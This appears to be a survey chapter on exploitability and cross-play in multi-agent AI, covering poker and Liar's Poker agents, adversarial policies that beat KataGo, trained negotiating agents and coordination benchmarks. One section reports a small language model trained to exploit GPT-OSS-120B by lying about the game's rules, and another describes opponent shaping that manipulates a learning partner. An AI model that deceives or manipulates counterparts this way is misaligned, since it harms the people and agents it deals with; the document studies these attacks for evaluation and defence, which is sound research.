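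Tests of the learned best-response method used games where exploitability can be calculated exactly. Against an agent trained with A2C, a standard learning method, it found 93% of the true exploitability in Leduc poker and 97% in the bluffing game Liar's Dice. In two-player hold'em, it found 99% against a player who acts at random, while local best response found 65%. Against a player who always calls, it found only 69%, while local best response found 99% because its assumption about future play was exactly right for that opponent. Running both methods and keeping the higher bound is therefore safer than relying on either alone. Where an exact calculation is possible, it is also much faster, taking 30 microseconds in Leduc poker compared with 150 seconds for the learned method.

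In chess, the exploiter learned to beat an agent trained on 50,000 batches of positions, but not versions trained on 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues think the exploiter failed because it never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. It is less likely that the chess agent had no weaknesses, since it couldn't beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5. In Go, the exploiter found a way to win, but took longer to learn it when the agent searched more before each move.

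Timbers and colleagues suggest using the difficulty of finding a weakness as a separate measure. A strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play and a program that always resigns are equally exploitable, because a best response beats both every time. But the first program's weakness is much harder to find. This difficulty may be more useful than the worst case for predicting exploitation, since real opponents also have to find a weakness before they can profit from it. However, the result depends on the learner used for the search, and a different learner might find the clever line sooner.

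Their results also show that a strong opponent can win far less than the maximum possible. The A2C agent was slightly more exploitable than random play in both Leduc poker and Liar's Dice. A near-equilibrium player won only 30% of the maximum possible against it in Leduc poker, but 87% in Liar's Dice. The agent's exploitability alone would not have predicted this difference.

### A Liar's Poker agent during training

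In Liar's Poker, each player holds private digits and bids on how often a digit appears across all hands, such as "four 2s". The other players can raise the bid or challenge it. If they all challenge, the bidder wins one unit from each of them when the bid is correct and pays each of them one unit when it isn't. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained an agent called Solly by self-play on a small version of the game, with three digits per player, each from 1 to 3.

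They saved versions of Solly at different stages of training and trained new exploiters against each. In the three-player game, one exploiter faced two copies of Solly. It won about 1.0 units per round against an early version, but only about 0.25 against more advanced ones. Winning every round with a correct bid would earn 2. A larger exploiter network did no better. The final 0.25 is still a lower bound on how much Solly can be exploited, and the fall shows only that Solly became harder for this kind of learner to exploit. Some weaknesses may have disappeared, and others may only have become harder to find.

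The two-player version allows a comparison with opponents who weren't trained to beat Solly.

| Opponent | Hands | Solly's winnings per 100 hands | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,000 | +19 | 3 |
| o3 | 1,000 | +9 | 3 |
| Expert humans | 100 | −4 | 10 |
| Trained exploiter | 1,000 | −12 | 3 |

Solly had a weakness worth at least about 12 units per 100 hands, but neither language model found it, and both lost. The sample of human play is too small to show whether the experts found it. Dewey and colleagues concluded from the models' written reasoning that the models didn't adapt to their opponent or look for habits in its past play. Newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also did worse than Solly when they played without help, although they played only 200 hands each. Solly is a small network that can only play Liar's Poker, so training on the game mattered more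 here than general capability.

In a three-player game, a lone exploiter may not show the worst case. When Solly played two copies of o3, one copy won 15 units per 100 rounds, the other lost 12 and Solly lost 3. Dewey and colleagues suspect that one copy's honest bids revealed its hand to the other, which used the same strategy. An exploiter trained alone against two copies of Solly can't benefit from that kind of accidental help.

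### Language models scored by exact best responses

Exact scoring is easy when a table lists the payoff for every pair of moves. A program calculates each move's average payoff against the opponent's stated probabilities and picks the move with the highest average.

Nie and colleagues scored the small language model from an earlier section this way and divided its behaviour into three regimes. The first is recall, in which the model reproduces a memorised answer to a famous game. Adding solved examples to the prompt didn't teach it a method, and success on new two-action games fell from 34% to 10%. A simple rule that always picks the move with the best worst case succeeded on 72%.

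After training on solved games, the model entered a second regime, in which it approximately computed equilibria. Its answers were about equally good when Nie and colleagues reordered the rows and columns, as expected if it had learned a general method.

The third regime is a breakdown in games with about twelve actions per player. To find out why, Nie and colleagues hid three-action games inside twelve-action tables by adding moves that no sensible player would use. The trained model solved 95% of these but only 1% of ordinary twelve-action games, so table size alone can't explain the breakdown. But badly formatted answers also count as failures, and a version trained on somewhat larger games never produced a valid list of twelve probabilities.

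A good score can also come from an easy game. In twenty-action games with normally distributed payoffs, choosing every action equally often succeeded every time. Scores on such tests should therefore be compared with those of simple rules like this one. The evidence is also narrow, because most of it comes from one model with 9 billion parameters.

In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), a language model repeatedly rewrites game-playing search programs and keeps the ones that perform well. The researchers computed the programs' exact exploitability in three small games. The new search method was less exploitable than the standard one in all three, although reducing exploitability was not a goal of the system. In Leduc poker, the new method was less exploitable with 100 simulated games per move than the standard method was with 1,000.

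The system had also written code that guesses an opponent's hidden cards from its actions. Adding this code raised exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc poker and from 0.47 to 0.57 in Liar's Dice. The researchers attribute this to an opponent's ability to deceive a program that draws conclusions from its behaviour. The system had selected its game-specific code, including the guessing code, by its results against a series of training opponents. Choosing programs by match results can therefore favour components that a worst-case opponent can exploit.

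### Interactions without a list of moves

An exact best response requires a list of possible moves, a payoff for every outcome and the agent's probability of making each move in every situation it might face. Few of these conditions hold for a language model that negotiates in ordinary language. Any sentence is a possible move, and the model's private information includes its owner's instructions, which researchers can't list in full as they can the 1,326 possible poker hands. The method of Timbers and colleagues has the same limit because it needs an exact probability for each piece of hidden information.

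Researchers could still compute a best response if the agents exchanged only prices. In the desk sale from the background section, suppose the buyer's agent refuses two offers and then accepts anything up to $95. If the seller loses nothing by waiting, its best response is to wait out the refusals and then ask for $95, which is $15 more than it would get under an even split. This calculation avoids the worst-case opponent who refuses every deal, because the seller maximises its own gain instead of minimising the buyer's. But the buyer's agent might accept more than $95 once the seller can also invent a rival offer or appeal to the buyer's sympathy, just as the poker program's exploitability didn't stay low when opponents used unfamiliar bet sizes.

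An agent's exploitability, even when computed correctly, doesn't predict how much ordinary opponents will win from it. Johanson and colleagues thought an opponent was unlikely to win as much as a poker program's exploitability allowed without already knowing the program's full strategy. That is less reassuring for a widely available negotiating agent, because a seller could get a copy and practise against it before making a real offer.

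## Opponents trained to beat one strong agent

A seller who practises against a copy of the buyer's agent is looking for a best response by trial and error. Researchers do the same when they build an exploiter, an agent trained only to beat or profit from one target. In the best-known result, an exploiter that plays Go badly can beat a program that plays better than any human.

### Freezing the target

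In self-play, an agent's opponent improves along with it. To train an exploiter, researchers instead freeze the target so that it stops learning, have the exploiter play it many times, and reinforce the moves that lead to higher rewards. The exploiter only has to find situations that this target handles badly and learn how to bring them about, which doesn't require becoming good at the game in general.

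As with the poker opponents in the previous section, its winnings are a lower bound on the target's exploitability. Suppose a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and the players swap seats equally often, so the value of the game is zero. An exploiter that wins a share w of the games averages w − (1 − w), so

e(target) ≥ 2w − 1.

If the exploiter wins 90% of its games, the target's exploitability is at least 0.8 out of a maximum of 1. If the exploiter wins half its games or fewer, this lower bound is useless.

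A high win rate could also mean that the exploiter is the better player. To rule this out, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023) looked for a cycle in which the exploiter beats the target, the target beats a third player, and the third player beats the exploiter. They also tracked how much computing went into training the exploiter, since beating the target with a stronger program trained for longer would prove little.

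### A bad Go player that beats KataGo

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learns by self-play and searches ahead before each move. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it uses 4,096 visits.

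The exploiters, which Wang and colleagues call adversaries, could run KataGo's neural network on any position but couldn't see its weights. An adversary could therefore predict KataGo's replies while searching ahead. It started with a random network and at first lost almost every game, much like the chess exploiter in the previous section. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it improved. The adversary could also learn from lost games, because its training included side tasks such as predicting which player would end up owning each point on the board.

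The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

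A second adversary, trained against the patched program, lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. If the two sides split the colours evenly, KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least 0.95.

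More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games when using 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

### The cycle and how far it spreads

The adversary's results form a cycle that runs from amateurs to a superhuman program.

| Winner | Loser | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
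| Adversary | KataGo | 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo | Top professionals | KataGo beat ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals |
| Amateurs | Adversary | Amateurs beat it, and so did novices when it played on a public server |

A 97.3% win rate corresponds to an Elo gap of about 620 points. A rating based only on these games would put the adversary far above KataGo, even though its games against amateurs would put it below them. Wang and colleagues note that the spinning-top theory of Czarnecki and colleagues suggests there should be few cycles involving a player as strong as KataGo. But most of the pools behind that theory contained no agents trained to beat a particular opponent, so they could easily miss a cycle like this one.

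Weaker versions of KataGo weren't always easier to exploit. Adversaries that beat the newest network also did well against a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not against an even earlier one.

The adversary did much worse against programs it hadn't trained on. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman. Those rates are still surprisingly high for an agent that loses to amateurs, especially as it was still predicting KataGo's replies.

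One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time without computer help. The expert won even after giving the bot nine handicap stones, a lead so large that a human professional who had it would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the ring attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. Many programs therefore share the weakness, although an adversary trained against one of them is poor at exploiting it in the others.

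### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of self-play games started from ring positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of its games against that network at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was to use later KataGo networks, which had at least twice as much of this training. For the second, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network from KataGo's. KataGo's developer had suggested that the type of network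 KataGo used judged groups of stones by a local method that failed on large groups.

The table shows how newly trained adversaries did against each defence.

| Defended program | Adversary's method | Program's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gets KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
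| After nine rounds | Ring, last adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

After the nine-round defence, the final program lost only a few percent of games to the earlier adversaries it had trained against. But it lost to new variations on the ring, which people find only subtly different and no harder to answer.

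The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the table won 4% of its games when the program used 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board* (2024), an article by the same research group, reports that the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

Because no defence stopped every attack, Tseng and colleagues also judge a program by how much computing it takes to train an adversary that beats it. The adversary that won 81% of its games needed less than 5% of the computing used to train its target. Over their nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them, which is why defenders struggle to keep up. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a faster search that finds situations an agent handles badly and doesn't require training an exploiter.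 Both defenders and attackers could use it to find weaknesses sooner.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the shared weakness, since the vision transformer had it too. A program that only plays an opponent with the same weakness is unlikely to discover it.

### A small language model that learned to lie

Exploiters can also learn to profit from language models in games where both sides could gain. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, built a game called Trust-and-Split, in which two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each player privately gets rock, paper or scissors, and the one with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, while the other values it at 1. The players exchange one message each, then simultaneously request a number of coins. If the requests add up to more than ten, the coins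 are split in proportion to them.

If both players always ask for everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, so they average 27.5. If they tell the truth and give all the coins to whoever values them more, they average 50. But a player who trusts the other can lose heavily if the other lies.

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's much larger open-weight model. After about 50 training steps, or roughly 3,200 games at 64 games per step, the small model began to exploit the large one, and its advantage kept growing. The result is an average over three training runs.

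One of the small model's tactics was to misstate the rules. In one conversation, it had scissors and GPT-OSS-120B had rock. It claimed that scissors beat rock, so it should get more of the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In another such conversation, GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning dealt with the arithmetic and didn't consider that its opponent might be lying. GPT-OSS-120B was running at low reasoning effort, and might have caught the lie at a higher setting.

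The same method worked against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model also running at low effort. The trained opponent began to exploit it after about 150 steps. This was a single run because training against a commercial model is slow and costs more. Even so, the run took only about $300 in fees and 56 hours on one graphics processor.

### A target that reciprocates

Piche and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter agents to reciprocate, using a method called Advantage Alignment. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens a move if it leads to a better result than expected. Leaving out the discounting over time, Advantage Alignment uses

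own gain + β × (own past gains) × (opponent's gain),

where a gain is the amount by which a result beats expectations and β sets the strength of the added term. If the agent has recently done well, this term strengthens moves that help the opponent. If it has done badly, the term strengthens moves that hurt the opponent. The agent therefore learns to cooperate with partners who treat it well and to punish those who don't.

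The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split. The greedy agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the cooperative ones trained to maximise the two players' combined points.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's points | Second agent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Greedy | Cooperative | 50.6 | 17.5 |
| Greedy | Reciprocating | 30.0 | 26.2 |
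| Cooperative | Reciprocating | 37.1 | 44.9 |
| Reciprocating | Reciprocating | 41.6 | 41.6 |

Against a reciprocating agent, cooperating earns 37.1 points and acting greedily earns only 30.0, so when Piche and colleagues trained new exploiters against frozen reciprocating agents, the exploiters learned to cooperate. The reciprocating agents resisted exploitation but still harmed cooperative partners by taking more than an even share.

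A 7-billion-parameter model resisted a method that succeeded against the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS-120B, so size didn't predict which model would be exploited. But only the smaller model had trained on this game, so the comparison doesn't show that small models are generally safer. Two of the eight reciprocating agents also ended up greedy, and an attempt to train one from another model family failed. As Piche and colleagues acknowledge, tests against trained exploiters don't establish a worst-case guarantee.

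### A trained buyer against larger models

The exploiters in Go and Trust-and-Split used tricks that a careful opponent could see through. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer whose skills were less specific to its target. The buyer and the fixed seller it practised against were both copies of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. They haggled over 802 real products, each with a private budget for the buyer and a private cost for the seller. When a deal was worthwhile for both sides, the buyer's reward was

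(budget − price) / (budget − cost),

which is its share of the surplus. Failing to agree earned it zero, and offering more than its budget earned it −1. A filter kept the seller from selling below cost, so the buyer couldn't profit from that kind of mistake.

At first, the buyer learned to open with very low offers, and many negotiations broke down. It then moderated its offers and closed more deals. Later, it returned to lower opening offers but kept the seller talking and closed about 90% of the deals. For one product, the untrained buyer opened at $50 and soon offered its whole budget of $56. The trained buyer opened at $10 and paid $30.

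Liu and colleagues then tested the trained buyer on 128 new products against the same kind of seller. Its average reward was 0.77, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort, 0.34 for Kimi K2 Thinking, which has about a trillion parameters, and 0.01 for the untrained 30-billion-parameter model. In completed deals, the trained buyer got 84% of the surplus and GPT-5.4 got 44%. With these shares, the trained buyer would pay about $66 for the desk in the background section, and GPT-5.4 would pay about $82.

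The buyers also faced GPT-5.4 as the seller, which the trained buyer had never encountered. The trained buyer's reward fell to 0.41, but GPT-5.4's reward as a buyer fell by a similar proportion, to 0.18. The trained buyer therefore kept its lead, which suggests that it had learned a widely useful way of bargaining. The Go adversary, by contrast, lost nearly all its strength against unfamiliar programs.

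It is less clear that the trained buyer exploited GPT-5.4. It reached a deal in 75% of negotiations, compared with 91% for GPT-5.4 as the buyer. Liu and colleagues report 0.408 as both its average reward and its share of the surplus in completed deals, but these figures should differ if a quarter of negotiations fail. If 0.408 is the share in completed deals, the average reward is about 0.31 and the seller got most of the surplus in those deals. If it is the average reward, the buyer got about 54% of the surplus in completed deals. Either way, the buyer did better than the larger models in the same role, but it took at most slightly more than half the surplus.

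When Liu and colleagues told the Qwen3 seller to be stubborn and refuse nearly all offers, the trained buyer's reward fell to 0.12. This was still better than GPT-5.4's reward of about zero.

### Shaping an opponent that is still learning

All of these targets were frozen. A target that keeps learning can correct its mistakes, but another agent can also influence what it learns, which is called opponent shaping. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested this with two copies of the 2-billion-parameter language model Gemma 2.

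One copy learned in the ordinary way, updating after each 20-round game to increase its reward. The other, the shaper, updated only after five such games, to increase its total reward across them. It could therefore learn to accept a worse result in one game if this changed its opponent's behaviour in later ones. The shaper also saw a running count of past outcomes. The table shows average points per round after training.

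| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching Pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper cooperated often enough to keep the learner cooperating, then gradually defected more. In Matching Pennies, the learner could have broken even by choosing heads or tails with equal probability, but it lost almost every round, so learning made it more exploitable.

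Since both players started from the same model, a gap in general capability can't explain these results. Garcia Segura and colleagues also found that giving an ordinary learner extra information about past rounds wasn't enough to produce the same results. In Stag Hunt, where both players do best by coordinating, the shaper raised its opponent's payoff along with its own. All the experiments used one small model and games with two moves per player, so they don't show whether larger models can shape one another through conversation.

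Tseng and colleagues suggest defending a Go program by continuing to update it while adversaries try to learn how to beat it. This might close weaknesses as adversaries find them but, given these results, a shaper could also use the updates to create new ones.

### Does anyone have this much access?

These experiments show that an agent's general rank doesn't limit how much a lower-ranked opponent can win against it. In a zero-sum game like Go, the only limit is the agent's exploitability. The adversary trained against KataGo came close to that limit, even though amateurs could beat the adversary.

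As with the poker programs, real opponents rarely know their target this well, let alone get thousands of practice games against it. KataGo's history supports this objection. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before their adversaries did.

On the other hand, anyone can download KataGo or GPT-OSS-120B, and anyone with an account can query a commercial model. If millions of people use the same model to negotiate, even an expensive exploiter could be worth training. Only one person has to find the weakness, because others may be able to copy the method, as Go players did with the ring attack.

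Someone with access to a model still doesn't have access to the private instructions and budget of a buyer's agent that uses it, and the agent's developer can replace the model or limit the number of queries. The original KataGo adversary stopped working after an update to KataGo and needed more training. Such changes give less protection against an exploiter that has learned a method that works on many sellers, as the trained buyer did, than against one that has learned a trick that works on one version of a model.

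A developer could look for weaknesses in an agent by training its own exploiters before release. Even if they all fail, an outsider's exploiter might succeed. Tseng and colleagues, for example, trained new adversaries that beat programs that had learned to defeat earlier adversaries.

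## Cross-play with partners an agent has not met

An exploiter plays thousands of practice games against its target, but most agents will deal with partners they have never met, such as a person or another company's assistant. Researchers simulate these encounters with cross-play, pairing agents that trained separately. Most of this work uses cooperative games, where all players receive the same score, so it mainly measures whether agents can work together.

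### Reading a cross-play table

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game with ten levers to explain the problem. Two players who can't communicate each pull one lever. They score 1 point if they both pull the same one of nine levers, 0.9 if they both pull the tenth, and nothing if they pull different levers.

An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine better levers, but separate training runs can settle on different ones. Suppose four runs produce agents A, B, C and D, which pull levers 2, 5, 5 and 8. In the table, rows are the first player and columns are the second.

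| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On the diagonal, each agent plays with the partner it trained with, in this case its own copy. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the standard summary of such a table for S agents:

self-play average = sum of the diagonal entries / S

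cross-play average = sum of all other entries / (S × (S − 1)).

Here the self-play average is 4/4, or 1, and the cross-play average is 2/12, or about 0.17. The gap of 0.83 measures how much the agents rely on conventions that only their training partners share.

Agents can avoid the problem by all pulling the 0.9 lever, the only one that two strangers can both tell apart from the rest. They then score 0.9 with one another, which is slightly worse than A to D in self-play but far better in cross-play. The gap between their self-play and cross-play scores is zero, but it is also zero for agents that pull levers at random and average about 0.1 with any partner. The gap is therefore informative only alongside the cross-play average.

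### Hanabi

Hu and colleagues ran the same test in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own. Players give each other hints about colours and numbers, and try to stack the cards of each colour in the right order for a maximum of 25 points.

Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, and the agents differed in their random starting point or network design. All four methods were based on SAD, the leading learning method for Hanabi at the time. Some added a task in which the agent predicts which of its own cards it can play, and some added Other-Play, the method Hu and colleagues proposed.

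| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so they don't show that SAD agents fail when paired with each other. One SAD agent used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while another took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Other-Play prevents many such conventions by giving each player a different random relabelling of the colours during training, so that a code that depends on a particular colour stops working.

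Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. The participants averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point. Cross-play between agents this similar can greatly overstate how well an agent will work with people.

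A smaller gap between self-play and cross-play scores doesn't guarantee much better results with other kinds of partner. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) compares Other-Play with off-belief learning, a method whose basic version uses no conventions, in three-player Hanabi. Other-Play scored 23.98 in self-play and 17.36 in cross-play, while off-belief learning scored 20.52 and 20.41. Off-belief learning led by about three points in cross-play, but by less than one when paired with a program that imitates human players (13.10 to 12.18).

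### Overcooked

Self-play produces excellent Go and poker programs, but it fails when agents must cooperate with partners they have not met. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, point to the difference between competition and cooperation. In their competitive example, an agent plans for the best possible opponent and expects 3 points, but gets 7 if the human makes a mistake. In their cooperative example, the agent plans for a perfect partner and expects a score of 8, but a human mistake leaves them both with 1.

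One study tested agents in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share the points for each soup they deliver. Agents trained through self-play did very well with their own copies but much worse with a program that imitated human play. In a test with 60 people, an agent trained with a model of human play scored higher overall than agents trained only with other agents. It was ahead in three of the five kitchens and about level in the other two.

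The advantage was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits. In one kitchen, these agents would circle in only one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

Collecting human games is expensive, so Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used varied artificial partners instead. They trained 32 self-play agents separately and saved each one at the start, middle and end of its training. They then trained a new agent to work with all the saved versions. The table compares this agent with one trained only with the finished versions, by the number of dishes each delivered per game with partners it had not met.

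| Partner | Trained with all versions | Trained with finished versions only |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| New self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The last row partly reflects the training pool, which included other untrained agents. But the agent also scored highest in a study with 114 people, who preferred it to the alternatives.

Training with a varied pool of partners can still leave an agent unprepared for what real partners want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent trained this way that kept adding onions when a player wanted to make tomato soup, which spoiled the soups. Its training partners had different habits, but the agent failed because none of them preferred tomatoes.

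### The state of the field in 2026

These early studies established the standard tests, but nobody has yet found a training method that works reliably with all new partners. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that training with more varied partners often isn't enough. *JaxAHT* (2026) compares many training methods in Hanabi, Overcooked and a foraging game, and finds that none is consistently best. Methods that explicitly model the partner help mainly when the players have distinct roles.

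Newer tests also use harder partners. In *ConventionPlay* (2026), some partners adapt during play, so the agent has to find out which conventions those partners can follow. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) test an agent whose partner is sometimes out of sight. The agent infers where the partner is and what it tends to do. It had the highest average score on three benchmarks.

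Wolski and colleagues examined whether varying only the random starting point is enough for cross-play. They trained Other-Play agents for the cooperative game Yokai using 22 versions of the code and discarded 11 whose agents played badly. Agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from different versions, so the differences in code had little effect on their scores. But the study covered only one game, and all the agents had learned by Other-Play. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes a broader form of cross-play that pairs agents trained by different methods.

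It is less clear whether cross-play rankings hold when the partners are human. Strouse and colleagues' best agent ranked first with both artificial and human partners. But *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers rarely test directly whether the rankings carry over, and describes a planned study with 100 participants to do so.

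### Choosing the partners

An agent's rank can also depend on which partners researchers choose and how they combine the results. In this invented example, three agents each cook with an expert, an average player and a beginner. The numbers in the first three columns are dishes delivered.

| Agent | Expert | Average player | Beginner | Average | Worst result | Largest regret | Average share of best possible |
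|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 20 | 10 | 4 | | | | |
| X | 20 | 8 | 0 | 9.3 | 0 | 4 | 60% |
| Y | 12 | 8 | 4 | 8.0 | 4 | 8 | 80% |
| Z | 17 | 7 | 2 | 8.7 | 2 | 3 | 68% |

Agent X has the highest average result, and agent Y has the highest worst-case result. Agent Z has the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the difference between the best possible result with a partner and the agent's own result with that partner. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) uses all three measures and suggests judging agents by their worst-case result when it must not fall below some threshold, as in surgery.

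The average also depends on how many partners of each kind are in the set. If researchers add two more beginners, Y leads with 6.4 dishes, followed by Z with 6.0 and X with 5.6. Copies can distort Elo ratings for the same reason. Adding copies doesn't change the worst result or the largest regret, but a single unusual partner can determine both.

*JaxAHT* uses the type of score in the last column, which keeps an agent from looking bad merely because its partner is weak. The best possible result is usually unknown, so researchers estimate it by training an agent specially for each partner. *JaxAHT* finds that training such an agent from scratch often gives too low an estimate, which makes the tested agents look better than they are.

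Villin and colleagues train an agent against the mix of partners that is worst for it. In theory, this guarantees a minimum average result for any mix of the training partners, but not for partners outside that set. The Melting Pot benchmark places agents among fixed background populations, so its scores also depend on which agents those populations contain.

### Language models playing with their own copies

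*The Collaboration Gap* (2025) tests whether language models can work with an unfamiliar partner by discussing a plan, without an agreed protocol. Two studies from 2026 examine what models do when they can't talk to their partner.

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, gave 13 models games with a single round and told each model that the other players were its copies. For two-player games, their score is

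(a − N)/(O − N) if a ≥ N, and (a − N)/(N − W) otherwise,

where a is the players' combined payoff and O and W are the best and worst possible combined payoffs. N is the combined payoff at the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. A score of 1 is therefore the best possible outcome, 0 matches this equilibrium and −1 is the worst possible outcome.

Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven types of two-player game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four. Most of the smaller open-weight models beat the benchmark in some games but did badly when players had to choose different actions. Several scored below −0.5 there, probably because copies that reason alike tend to make the same choice. Larger open-weight models didn't consistently outperform smaller ones. In team games with three actions, most models fell below the benchmark, although Sinishaw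 and colleagues didn't test the two leading models there because of the cost.

All of these results come from self-play, so they cover only the diagonal of a cross-play table, where each model plays its own copy. A model that cooperates with its copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma beats the benchmark, but a different model might defect against it.

The benchmark is also less demanding than its name suggests. In one example, two players get 3 and 2 if they both choose A, and 1.2 each if they randomise as in the worst equilibrium. Both choosing A earns a perfect score, even though it is itself an equilibrium and gives one player more than the other.

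### Language models in mixed groups

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested five models with copies of themselves and with other partners. In the game, six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player contributes 0, 2 or 4 units to a common fund. If the fund ends below its target of 120 units, or 20 per player if shared equally, all players risk losing everything they have left. The chance of loss varied between games. Groups do best by contributing nothing when that chance is below one half and exactly 120 units when it is above.

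The table shows results from self-play, where six copies of a model played together. The best possible average payoff was 25.5.

| Model | Groups that reached the target | Average payoff per player |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 20.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 5.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 18.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 10.9 |

Grok 4.20 always reached the target, but only by contributing far more than necessary. When Huynh and colleagues mixed two models in a group, every other model earned more than Grok 4.20. All players in a group face the same risk, so whoever contributes less ends up with more. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units when it played with five copies of Grok 4.20, about half an equal share. Ranking the models by success in self-play would therefore have put Grok 4.20 in joint first place, even though it lost the most to other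 models.

Mixed groups also failed in ways that self-play didn't reveal. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players always reached the target, but groups of five with one Qwen3-235B reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen3-235B usually contributed nothing in the last round, and the others hadn't contributed enough to cover the shortfall.

Huynh and colleagues also placed each model among five scripted players. The models played optimally in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all of those an equal share happened to be optimal. Most models changed their contributions in response to their partners, but rarely in the way that would have earned them the most. Two models kept contributing large amounts after the outcome was settled.

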